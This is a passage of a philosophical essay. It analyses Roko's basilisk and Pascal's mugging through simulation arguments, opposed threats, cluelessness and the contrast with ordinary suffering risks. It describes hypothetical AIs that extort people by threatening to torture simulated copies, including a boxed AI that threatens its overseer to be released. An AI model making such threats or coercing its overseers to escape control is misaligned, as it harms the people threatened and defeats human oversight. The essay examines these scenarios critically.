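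The weighted rule also makes the reasoning more vulnerable to inflated claims than it is in Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's mugger could only raise the reward, but positing more copies raises both the probability and the stake. If the target cares about all the copies and qN is well below 1, doubling N roughly doubles the chance that the simulator exists and also doubles the number of victims, so the expected number of victims roughly quadruples. The unweighted rule prevents this by keeping the probability at or below q. However, it doesn't limit how long the punishment lasts, so a fanatic can still be moved by a threat of 10¹⁸ days of agony.

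The case for the weighted rule is easiest to see with many planets. Imagine a billion of them, each with one original, and a simulator on just one that runs a trillion copies. Of all these people, 99.9 per cent are copies. If all the planets really exist, indifference alone gives the same answer as the weighted rule. The two rules disagree when there is only one planet and "one in a billion" is the probability that someone who doesn't know assigns to its having such a simulator. Defenders of weighting think the answer should be the same in both cases. Critics reply that the trillion copies are not evidence of anything if nobody ever made them.

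Bostrom's best-known objection to weighting is the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have narrowed the field to two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Some defenders of weighting accept the philosopher's conclusion and argue that rival rules have consequences at least as strange. For example, some of those rules imply that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, since we would otherwise be surprisingly early members of it.

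Accepting that conclusion is harder when there is no limit to how many observers a hypothesis can contain. Suppose the target halves her prior each time the story multiplies the number of copies by ten. Despite this seemingly sensible scepticism, the weight of the hypothesis grows fivefold at each step, so her credence shifts towards ever larger numbers of copies. A defender can answer that no simulator has unlimited computing power. That is a good answer, but it makes the rule depend on a physical limit to stop a storyteller from raising her credence by adding copies.

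### Most simulators would have other interests

The 99.9 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that only the punishing AI would simulate her. Bostrom's *simulation argument*, published in 2003, gives a reason to doubt this. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation. The Global Priorities Institute notes in a summary of later work that the argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20 per cent.

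Nothing in this argument favours a simulator that tortures people for disobedience. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that people will run at least thousands of large simulations of societies within a century, barring catastrophe or strict regulation, but for research, entertainment or profit. Let r be the prior probability that simulators of this kind exist and M the number of copies they run of the target. If we treat the two kinds of simulator as alternatives, her credence in being a copy whom the AI will punish becomes, on the weighted rule,

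qN/(qN + rM + 1).

With r at 1 per cent and M at a trillion, the same as N, this probability falls from 99.9 per cent to about one in ten million. She should now be almost certain that she is in a simulation run for a history project, not by the punishing AI. Anyone who finds this certainty ridiculous has a reason to doubt the weighted rule. The storyteller can reply that the punishing AI runs vastly more copies than everyone else combined, but that claim is much more specific than the original one and needs its own support.

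### Would the copies be conscious, and would they be her?

If simulated people feel nothing, nobody suffers when the AI tortures them, and anyone who is in pain, or even mildly bored, can conclude that they are not simulated. Saad says it is unclear whether any existing computer technology is the right sort to produce consciousness. If technological progress continues through the next century, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that people will not run them on a large scale.

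On the unweighted rule, the target's credence in being a copy falls in proportion to her doubt that copies could be conscious. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they could be, her credence falls by 40 per cent. On the weighted rule, this doubt hardly matters if N is large enough. With q at one in a billion and N at a trillion, cutting the chance of consciousness from certainty to 60 per cent lowers her credence only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Even if she put that chance at 1 per cent, her credence would be about 91 per cent.

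Whether a copy would be the same person as the person being threatened matters less than it may seem, because the threat only requires her to be unsure whether she is already in the simulation. Prinz (2013), discussing the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a view on which a person survives if there is continuity between her past and future selves, so that she might survive a gradual conversion into digital form. An AI that reconstructs someone from old records long after her death provides nothing like this continuity, so she can reasonably deny that she will wake up in the simulation. But this doesn't protect her if she is already a copy, since a copy who shares her theory of personal identity is in as much danger as any other.

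The copies also don't need to be exact. A future AI will probably know far too little about most people alive today to reproduce their minds, but it could still invent people who believe they are living in the 2020s and reading about a basilisk. Inexact copies are less useful to the AI, though, because it wants to influence the original person, and the less a copy resembles her, the less the copy's choice is connected to hers.

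### Why run the copies at all?

The timing problem may not help the target, but it still applies to the AI. A copy cannot help create a superintelligence that already exists, and the original made her choice before the AI ran the first copy. A boxed AI is in a better position because Dave can still let it out.

So the AI needs the original to have been swayed by the thought that she might be a copy, and it can bluff more easily here than in the version without simulations because she can't check whether any copies exist. An AI that ran none would frighten her just as much and would save the resources that the simulations and torture would take. Dr. Evil has to take his letter seriously only because Elga stipulates that its senders are honest. Dave has no such assurance, and unless he can inspect the machine, his AI has no need to carry out its threat.

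An AI that follows a logical decision theory may make copies to predict people rather than to frighten them. It may want to know whether a real threat would have made the original person comply, and the obvious way to find out is to model her. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that the best predictive model of a human being might be detailed enough to be a person, so prediction could create conscious copies as a by-product. But the AI has its answer as soon as the model refuses. Torturing the model afterwards wouldn't improve the prediction, so the AI would need a further reason to do it. If that reason were simply enjoyment, the AI might also torture models that complied.

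The demand is another weak point. The Philosophy Defense Force wants surrender within ten minutes, and Dave's AI wants to leave its box. Both can tell this to the original and the copies. A future AI cannot send a message to someone in the past, and if it told the copies what it wanted, anyone who had received no message would know that she was the original. It therefore has to leave the copies as uninformed as she is. They must guess what would count as obedience, and their guess depends on which AI they imagine. Roko's AI wanted donations to reduce existential risk, but other simulators might want something else, or the opposite.

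Even when the threateners are honest, their target can counter this kind of threat by making more copies. Elga admits some discomfort with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battle station with hundreds of brains in vats that believe they are Dr. Evil, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When he read the letter, he should then think he was more likely to be one of those brains, and fight on. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions.

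### What simulation does to far-future stakes

The chance that you are simulated can also make enormous stakes less compelling. Brian Tomasik, a negative utilitarian who writes about reducing suffering, argues this in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). He challenges the belief that the far future matters so much more than the present that helping anyone now is negligible except for its long-run effects.

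If civilisations like ours go on to run enormous numbers of minds, they may simulate people in our position. Most of those simulations would probably be short, since many short ones take no more computing power than a single long one. Someone in a short simulation has no far future to influence, but she can still help the beings around her. Tomasik treats a person as all her copies at once, because they make the same choices. Only her unsimulated copies achieve anything by working for the far future, while all her copies can relieve suffering nearby, provided that the simulation includes the beings she is helping.

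He estimates the ratio of the value of far-future work to the value of short-term work as

T × D/(e + F).

| Symbol | What it stands for | Tomasik's guess |
|---|---|---|
| T | how much more intense and controllable future experiences are than present ones | 10⁴ |
| D | the discount for how much harder the far future is to influence | 10⁻³ |
| e | sentience on Earth in the next century or two, as a share of all that an average civilisation later runs | perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
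| F | the share of that later sentience in detailed simulations of planets at our stage | 10⁻⁶ |

If nobody ever runs such simulations, F is zero and the ratio is at least 10³¹. If F is one in a million, the ratio drops to about 10⁷, which still heavily favors far-future work. A larger future then makes little difference, because it brings more simulations and proportionally lowers the chance of being an original. Tomasik treats these figures as a rough guess, not a refutation of longtermism. He thinks F could be almost 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵, so the ratio could easily be off by many orders of magnitude.

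Tomasik doesn't need to be confident that we are simulated. A chance of 1 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent, is enough, because if the simulations exist, helping nearby beings also has an astronomical effect. This argument itself relies on a modest probability and an enormous number of copies, but Tomasik denies that it is a strong case of Pascal's mugging, because he thinks advanced civilisations are reasonably likely to run many simulations of people on Earth. That seems fair, although his conclusion also depends on the copies being conscious and on each of them counting separately. Some people think a thousand identical experiences of pain are hardly worse than one. Tomasik replies that in an infinite universe every possible experience probably occurs somewhere anyway, so on their view preventing pain could never do any good.

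A similar argument, which Tomasik draws from suggestions by the economist Robin Hanson and by Yudkowsky, partly answers Pascal's mugging. In a universe large enough for a mugger to hold N lives in his power, a huge number of people will meet liars, pranksters or hallucinations who claim the same power, and that number grows with N. The probability that any one target really controls the fate of N people is then roughly k/N, for some constant k. The expected number of lives at stake is N times this probability, or about k, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky has pointed out that building such a penalty on large numbers directly into one's prior probabilities can leave a person unable to believe she has enormous influence, whatever evidence she sees.

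This answer works against a mugger who threatens to torture N strangers, because only one person in a vast crowd could really be deciding their fate. It is much weaker against a simulator that threatens N copies of the target, because every copy hears the threat and, if the simulator is sincere, the threat is true of every copy.

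## Do opposite threats cancel out in an expected-value calculation?

Suppose someone finds the earlier objections to the basilisk persuasive but not conclusive. She still sees a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that a future AI will punish her with 10⁴⁰ days of agony for refusing to serve it. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁰ expected days of agony, so obeying seems to have the higher expected value. But if she counts possibilities this remote, she also has to count an AI that would punish her for obeying.

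### The many-gods objection

Pascal's critics made the same point about God. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. If we add a god who saves only Muslims to Pascal's table, Islam has infinite expected value too. Both religions still have a higher expected value than atheism, so critics also add a god who favours sceptics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* describes the "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who become theists out of self-interest. Every option now offers some chance of an infinite reward, and so has infinite expected value.

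In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan (2018) argues that this version of the objection goes too far. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins only if they draw the white one. The first ticket is obviously better, however good the prize is. Yet if the prize is infinitely good, both tickets have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values doesn't show which is better.

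Duncan therefore replaces infinity with H, an arbitrarily large finite number. Let p_c be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, and p_s the probability of a god who saves only sceptics. Christian belief then has a higher expected value than scepticism only if

p_c − p_s > f/H,

where f is some ordinary number that depends on the earthly costs and benefits. Because H is so large, the right side is practically zero, and the advice depends on which god is more probable.

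Duncan argues that nobody can tell which god is more probable. Scripture slightly favours the first, but morality slightly favours the second, because it is less appalling to reward people for respecting a lack of evidence than to exclude them for it. He puts both probabilities at a small fraction of 1 per cent at most, so any difference between them is too small for human judgement to detect. The wager therefore gives no reason to choose either belief or scepticism.

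### Opposed basilisks

Opposed basilisks are just as easy to invent. Two possible AIs might have incompatible goals, so anyone who helps create the first makes the second less likely, and the second punishes her for it. Another AI might punish people who give in to extortion, because giving in encourages more of it.

In recent exchanges on LessWrong, people who take the basilisk seriously have replied that these threats need not cancel exactly. A simple threatener only has to want to exist and to punish people who didn't help. An AI that punishes obedience to the simple threatener needs a rival and a policy about that rival's supporters, so it is more complicated and presumably less likely. The simple version is also much better known, so more people might respond to it.

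Pascal's defenders have tried similar replies. Some exclude bizarre or untraditional gods as not being "genuine options", although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is hard to distinguish from prejudice. Simplicity is a better reason than tradition for excluding rivals, but the basilisk is less simple than it looks. Each possible AI would demand help for itself, and helping one usually makes others less likely. An AI that is certain to exist has much less reason to make threats, so most versions of the story already include the rivals that were supposed to be an extra complication.

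An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips gains nothing if humans build one that fills it with staples. This weakens the reply a defender can make, that AIs without human values would all gain from frightening humans and might act together. The basilisk's fame doesn't help the defender much either, since what people have read about on the internet has little bearing on which AI somebody eventually builds.

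Defenders also compare predicting a superintelligence to predicting a chess program. We can't foresee the program's moves, but we can be fairly sure it will give up a pawn before a queen. They are right about chess, but we know this because we know the rules of the game, and nobody knows the corresponding rules for threats made by superintelligences. The defenders are probably right that the opposed threats don't cancel exactly, but they still have to show that the imbalance favours obedience.

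### A small revision reverses the advice

Let p be the probability that an AI will punish her for refusing, q the probability that one will punish her for complying, S the size of either punishment, and c what complying costs her. Complying has the higher expected value only if

(p − q)S > c.

This is Duncan's condition again, with punishment in place of salvation. Suppose p is 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰, q is 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ and S is 10⁴⁰ days of agony. She then faces 10²⁰ expected days of agony if she refuses and 9 × 10¹⁹ if she complies. Complying therefore spares her 10¹⁹ expected days, which outweighs the loss of her savings.

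| p | q | Expected days of agony spared by complying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | comply |
| 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | −10¹⁹ | refuse |
| 0.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | −10¹⁹ | refuse |
| 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | exactly the same | 0 | refuse, to save the cost |

Nobody could justify guessing 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ rather than 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, but the advice depends on which one she chooses. It would also change if the AI that punishes compliance did so for 12 per cent longer, or if she thought of one more such AI and gave it a probability of 2 × 10⁻²¹. The advice therefore depends on which AIs she happened to imagine. With a larger punishment of S = 10⁶⁰, the difference would be 10³⁹ days instead of 10¹⁹, but she would be no surer of its direction.

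Exact cancellation is just as hard to defend. If complying is as bad for her as 10,000 days of agony, she can ignore the two threats only if p exceeds q by less than 10⁻³⁶, or about one part in 10¹⁶ of either probability. People who say that opposed basilisks "cancel out" are claiming to know p and q far more precisely than anyone does, unless they have a reason to think the two must be equal.

Small revisions also change the best choice in everyday life, but usually only when the options are nearly equally good. If a commuter can't tell whether the bridge or the tunnel is faster, the difference is probably a minute or two, so it hardly matters which she takes. Here it is almost impossible to tell which option is better, yet on either set of guesses the wrong choice results in 10¹⁹ more expected days of agony.

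### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, asks how we can take account of consequences when we can't foresee most of them. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That may change which sperm fertilises an egg, and therefore who exists in later generations. One of those people might be a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But it is just as plausible that such a dictator would exist because nobody helped her.

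Greaves thinks we should give such counterparts equal credence. Their contributions to expected value then cancel exactly, leaving only the foreseeable effects, such as the old lady getting across. She calls this *simple cluelessness* and does not think it is a serious problem. But the cancellation depends on a principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers if we apply it without restriction. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much lower one, because red is only one colour among many. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks it clearly applies in some cases.

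*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have systematically better unforeseen effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets avert, but saving those children also affects the size of the population, which may matter more. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments differ in kind and don't mirror each other, so we can't assign each side a probability of one half just because the debate is inconclusive.

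Some basilisks resemble the old lady case, because the opposite threats cancel. An AI that tortures everyone who scratched their left ear today is exactly matched by one that tortures everyone who scratched their right ear, so together they give us no reason to avoid scratching either ear. The AIs in the LessWrong exchanges are different, because there is some reason to think a simple threatener is more likely and some reason to think its rivals matter more. This makes them a case of complex cluelessness, so we can't simply assume that the threats cancel.

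It doesn't follow that she should obey. Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should have *imprecise credences*, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose she considers every value from 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰ reasonable for both p and q. For some pairs of values, complying spares her 1.5 × 10²⁰ expected days of agony, and for others refusing spares her just as many. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better for every pair, so she may refuse. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better for any pair, so both obeying and refusing are wrong. The liberal rule seems more sensible here, if only because she has to do one or the other.

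Greaves also considers a sceptic who thinks that a rational person settles on precise credences, by whatever means, and then maximises expected value. She allows that the sceptic may be right. If so, someone who settles on 1.0 and 0.9 should obey the basilisk, and someone with exactly the same evidence who settles on 1.0 and 1.1 should defy it. That is consistent, but it is hard to see why either of them should give up their savings over a difference of 0.1 between two guesses.

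A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the cancellation may be unreliable even in the old lady example. This would make expected value harder to use in general, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to obey the basilisk.

### Should we believe larger threats less?

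The instability matters only because S is enormous. If p and q both fell quickly enough as S grew, the decision would depend on what the target would give up by complying, regardless of which probability was larger. To see how quickly they would have to fall, suppose that a threat of size S has probability 1/Sᵃ, so that its expected size is S × 1/Sᵃ, or S¹⁻ᵃ.

| a | Expected size if S is 10⁴⁰ | Expected size if S is 10⁸⁰ |
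|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

A larger threat counts for less when a is above 1, but if a is below 1, a storyteller can overcome any doubt by naming a large enough number. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 both represent great suspicion of large threats, so it takes a further argument to show that a should be above 1.

Probabilities can add up to one and still fall too slowly to offset the growing size of the threats. For example, someone could give a threat of 10 days a probability of 1/2, a threat of 100 days 1/4, a threat of 1,000 days 1/8, and so on. The expected sizes are then 5, 25 and 125 days, and they keep growing.

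Complexity might also make the probability fall. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the assumption that a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit needed to specify it, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less probable. If a full description of the mugger's powers and motives takes more than 332 bits, its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is low enough to offset a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Likewise, about 133 bits would offset a stake of 10⁴⁰. But the mugger can promise to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Offsetting that would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and describing the promise takes far fewer.

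Hanson points out that few people can ever decide the fate of a great many others, which makes the probability fall in proportion to the stake. Tomasik's answer to the mugger uses the same point. In Yudkowsky's version, no more than ten people can be solely responsible for any one outcome, and no more than ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. Someone who applies it takes the mugger seriously only to the extent that he offers evidence.

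Yudkowsky uses a story to illustrate the drawback that no evidence could overcome odds of a googolplex to one. When the mugger's target refuses him, he tears open the sky above the street, and the target still doesn't believe him. A few days later a colleague shows the target a simple theory that fits all the data on dark energy, but it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, so the target has to reject that too. The penalty is much less troublesome for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky estimates a prior probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would be responsible for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and our eyes take in far more every second. He could think of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and leverage, though he found the result unsatisfactory.

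The leverage penalty depends on the number of people affected, but the basilisk threatens only the target herself, for 10⁴⁰ days. She could base the penalty on days instead. If the threat is real, fewer than about 30,000 days of her life come before the punishment and 10⁴⁰ come during it. If she treats today as a random day of that life, her chance of finding herself on an ordinary day is about 3 in 10³⁶. Finding herself on one would then be strong evidence against the basilisk. This is close to the reasoning that predicts an early end for humanity, and many people distrust it for that reason. Anyone who applies the weighted rule for self-locating belief to days would also cancel the penalty exactly, because the rule favours the longer life in the same proportion.

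A less abstract reason for suspicion is that whoever makes up a threat chooses its size. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about paperclips. An agent claims to control the whole universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips from it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI gives in even if its credence in the threat is only 10⁻¹². A liar can threaten the whole universe as easily as a single warehouse, and has good reason to choose the universe, so the size of the threat is no evidence that it is real.

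A very large number may even be evidence against the threat, because a real threatener can only threaten what it has the power to do. In basilisk scenarios, the number comes from someone telling a story about the threatener rather than from the threatener itself. The example above used 10⁴⁰ days because complying would have had little expected benefit with a much smaller number. With a punishment of 10²⁰ days and the same probabilities, complying would have reduced the expected punishment by only a tenth of a day.

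This is a good reason to discount large threats, but it doesn't determine how much. Suppose that each time a threat grows tenfold, real threats of that size become five times rarer, while invented ones stay equally common. If invented threats greatly outnumber real ones, the chance that a given threat is real falls about fivefold at each step, but its expected size still doubles. The expected size would stop growing only if real threats became at least ten times rarer at each step. A known limit on an AI's resources would eventually guarantee this, but the storyteller can always suppose that physicists are wrong about the limit.

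*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a blunter policy of being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post presents this as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but concedes that someone whose credence falls as the stakes rise might still take some long shots, and that evidence might overcome even a strong prior against the mugger's claim.

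### Threats and promises

Whether a possible reward for refusing outweighs a threat depends partly on a person's values. Suppose again that p is 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰, but this time nobody punishes compliance. Instead, there is a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance that a kindly AI will give 10⁴⁰ happy days to anyone who refuses to give in to threats. A classical utilitarian who gives a happy day as much weight as a day of agony should refuse, because by complying she would avoid 10²⁰ expected days of agony but give up 2 × 10²⁰ expected happy days. Someone with a suffering-focused view who gives agony ten times the weight should comply. On the lexical version of that view, no number of happy days could make up for the agony, so she should comply however large the reward is.

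For someone who holds the lexical view, only suffering on the other side, not a good outcome, can offset the threatened suffering. Her decision then rests entirely on comparing p with q, which nobody knows how to do. If losing her savings isn't the kind of suffering that has priority, c counts for nothing against the threat. She should then obey if p is larger than q, even by one part in 10¹⁰⁰, and refuse if q is larger. The weighted version is less extreme, because c still counts and a large enough reward can outweigh a threat.

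Promises raise the same difficulty for views that value happiness. Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal extra happy days, which a strict negative utilitarian could have refused without calculating the offer's expected value. A classical utilitarian has to consider the offer, along with the possibility of another mugger who rewards people for turning the first one down. A mugger who knew he was dealing with a negative utilitarian would instead promise to prevent 10⁴⁰ days of somebody else's agony, and the negative utilitarian would then face the same difficulty.

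Probability discounting, which treats every probability below some threshold as zero, would let her ignore both p and q. Bounded value, which limits how much any outcome can count, would stop 10⁴⁰ days of agony from making up for a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

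## What separates basilisk scenarios from suffering risks with ordinary causes?

Probability discounting and bounded value would both let us dismiss the basilisk, but neither depends on why its probability is so low or who decided that its punishment would be so long. They might also rule out too much. A donor who ignores every chance below one in a billion can ignore the basilisk, but she may also have to ignore her own very small chance of preventing a vastly larger version of factory farming. People who work on suffering risks (s-risks) and think the basilisk is silly therefore need a better reason than a cut-off for dismissing it.

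### The case that s-risks are not Pascalian

In *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), Daniel (2017) asked his audience to remember one thing about the probability of s-risks: "This is not Pascal's wager!" He argued that Pascal relied on an arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, which gives no grounds for thinking one kind of hell more likely than another, but that concern about s-risks starts from scientific theories and ordinary knowledge of how the world works. Someone who weighs that evidence could remain very uncertain about the future and still conclude that the chance of an s-risk isn't negligible.

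Daniel's illustration comes from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man named Matt has to persuade Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her work, not out of sadism. Daniel says this exact story almost certainly won't happen, and one tormented mind would not be an s-risk, but he thinks many plausible futures resemble it. The first conscious machines might be unable to tell anyone that they are suffering. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might run simulations of conscious beings because they help it plan. Rival agents who all dislike suffering might still cause it while fighting over resources. He regards deliberate malice as a tiny part of the problem.

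The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we may ignore events that are improbable enough, but gives four reasons why s-risks are not among them. First, ruling out one route to astronomical suffering would not rule out the others. If digital minds proved impossible, the risks from animal farming and tyrants would remain. Second, the causes are familiar, since cruelty, carelessness and nature have already produced immense suffering. Third, new technology keeps adding ways to cause harm, including some that earlier generations could not have imagined, such as burning down a city in seconds. Fourth, the population may grow so large that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of it would still be astronomical. The Center concedes that nobody can calculate a precise probability.

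DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most powerful agents would want to use their resources for something other than creating suffering. Daniel, by contrast, thinks s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worries about extinction but not s-risks has the burden of proof. The two don't quite contradict each other, because DiGiovanni describes only the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction, while Daniel's comparison covers all s-risks. Neither gives a figure, so it is unclear how far apart their estimates are.

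### Five criteria

These arguments rely on several differences between s-risks and Pascal's wager at once. Five questions help separate these differences, and the more of them we can answer with a yes for a given scenario, the less Pascalian it looks.

1. Does the scenario rely on a known mechanism that has operated before?
2. Could evidence raise or lower its probability?
3. Does something other than the person making the claim fix the size of the stake?
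4. Does the recommendation keep its direction if the estimates change slightly?
5. Do many separate routes lead to the outcome, instead of one long chain of conditions?

Rulers have tortured people for disobedience for thousands of years, but this is only a loose precedent for the basilisk, because the victims had heard the threat or their suffering frightened other people. There is no known case of anyone punishing people purely to influence a choice they made before the punisher existed. A vengeful AI, which resembles the basilisk, has a better precedent in human attitudes. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when this deters nobody, and that an AI trained on human data might imitate the attitude. Such an AI would be an ordinary agential s-risk rather than a basilisk, because it would punish people whether or not the prospect of punishment had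 influenced them.

A risk without a precedent can still be supported by other evidence. In 1940 nobody had detonated a nuclear bomb, but physicists had already split uranium atoms and measured the energy released. DiGiovanni's discussion of s-risks suggests several things we might learn about how likely they are. If it is easy to design digital workers that don't suffer, even a fairly indifferent civilisation will probably do so. If cultivated meat removes the demand for animal products, animal farming becomes a less likely route. There is also some evidence of greater risk. Researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. Little was at stake, but the accident supports DiGiovanni's concern about a "near miss", in which an AI with almost the right values maximises what its makers wanted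 to prevent.

Basilisk scenarios are harder to test against evidence than suffering risks with ordinary causes. We might learn which decision theories advanced AIs tend to follow, and that would be relevant. But Horosphere's basilisk is by definition an AI that nothing dissuades from punishing, and it is hard to see what observation could count against that.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is one in a million or higher. A commenter named Richard replied that much smaller probabilities are also acceptable if they have robust support. If a good statistical model gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, he would take the number at face value. He reserves "Pascalian" for probabilities that are "more or less made up". The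 post's author preferred to lower a poorly supported estimate by some explicit amount and then act on the lower figure.

The case for taking s-risks seriously is stronger on the author's approach than on Richard's. Someone who starts at 5 per cent and cuts it a hundredfold for lack of evidence still ends up with a probability of one in 2,000. On Richard's approach, it matters that even the Center for Reducing Suffering has no model that produces a number, so at least some s-risk estimates are closer to Pascal's mugging than to the asteroid.

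Cutting a scenario's probability a hundredfold doesn't reduce its expected harm if its advocate can respond by making the stake a hundred times larger. S-risks with ordinary causes have physical limits, though loose ones. The number of farmed animals depends on space, energy and demand, and the number of digital minds depends on computing power. An advocate's estimates of these limits can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but she shouldn't be able to revise them just because somebody doubts the probability.

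The definition of an s-risk complicates this distinction slightly, because it guarantees that the suffering is vast. Daniel warns against arguing that we should prevent s-risks because we should prevent the worst risks and s-risks are by definition the worst. This argument leaves out how likely s-risks are, how easily we can prevent them and how many people are already trying. Anyone who uses it is relying on a definition to set the stakes, much as a storyteller raises the stakes by making an imagined punishment larger.

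The basilisk scenario's greatest weakness is that tiny changes to the estimates can reverse its advice from "obey" to "refuse". In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection, in which Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if many other possibilities are symmetrical with it. For suffering with an ordinary cause, such as cruelty to farmed animals, it is much harder to find a symmetrical reason to want more of it.

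Reducing s-risks remains a clear goal, but many individual projects might backfire. DiGiovanni doubts that work on *AI alignment*, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, reliably reduces s-risks. An aligned AI might be less likely to run programs that suffer for its own ends, or to start a destructive war. But it would also serve a malevolent ruler, it might spread life and its suffering to other planets, and it would be more exposed to near misses. DiGiovanni suggests looking for decisions in the near future that could lock in bad conditions for a very long time, because then we only have to predict events up to the lock-in. Daniel's toy example is an AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent an s-risk that lasts much longer than that.

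### Routes and chains

Suppose there are five independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one happens is about 4.9 per cent.

Suppose that a basilisk punishes someone only if seven conditions hold. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, and it has to become too powerful for anyone to stop. It has to care about influencing people who lived before it, and to conclude that a real punishment serves it better than a bluff. Its goals have to permit torture. It has to get hold of the target or a copy of her, and it has to want the thing she refused to do. If each condition has a 10 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of all seven is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

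These figures are invented, and giving each of the seven conditions a probability of one half instead would put the basilisk at 1 in 128. A sceptic can also lower the total by splitting "somebody builds a superintelligence" into designing the chips, raising the money and finding the electricity, and giving each step a probability of 10 per cent. The total shrinks although the event is the same, because she ignores that a company with the chips and the money will very probably find the electricity. Someone in 1900 could have used the same method to conclude that factory farming would never happen, by listing cheap feed, refrigerated transport, new drugs and shoppers who don't ask questions as separate conditions.

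Defenders of the basilisk can bias the calculation in the other direction by counting variants as separate routes, such as a friendly AI, a paperclip maximizer or an AI from another planet. A thousand variants with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each would add up to about one in ten thousand if they were independent, but nearly all of them need an AI that has some reason to carry out a punishment its target can't distinguish from a bluff. If the chance of that is one in a million, the variants that depend on it can't total more than one in a million, however many there are. The variants also make conflicting demands, so adding more doesn't strengthen the case for obeying any one of them.

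S-risks are subject to the same limit. *Non-Negligible* calls the pathways independent, but most of them need either widespread space settlement or huge numbers of conscious digital minds to reach a cosmic scale. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that either happens, and that each of the five pathways then has an independent 50 per cent chance. Each pathway still has a probability of 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one is 2% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 1.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent if the pathways were fully independent. Adding more pathways could not bring the total above 2 per cent.

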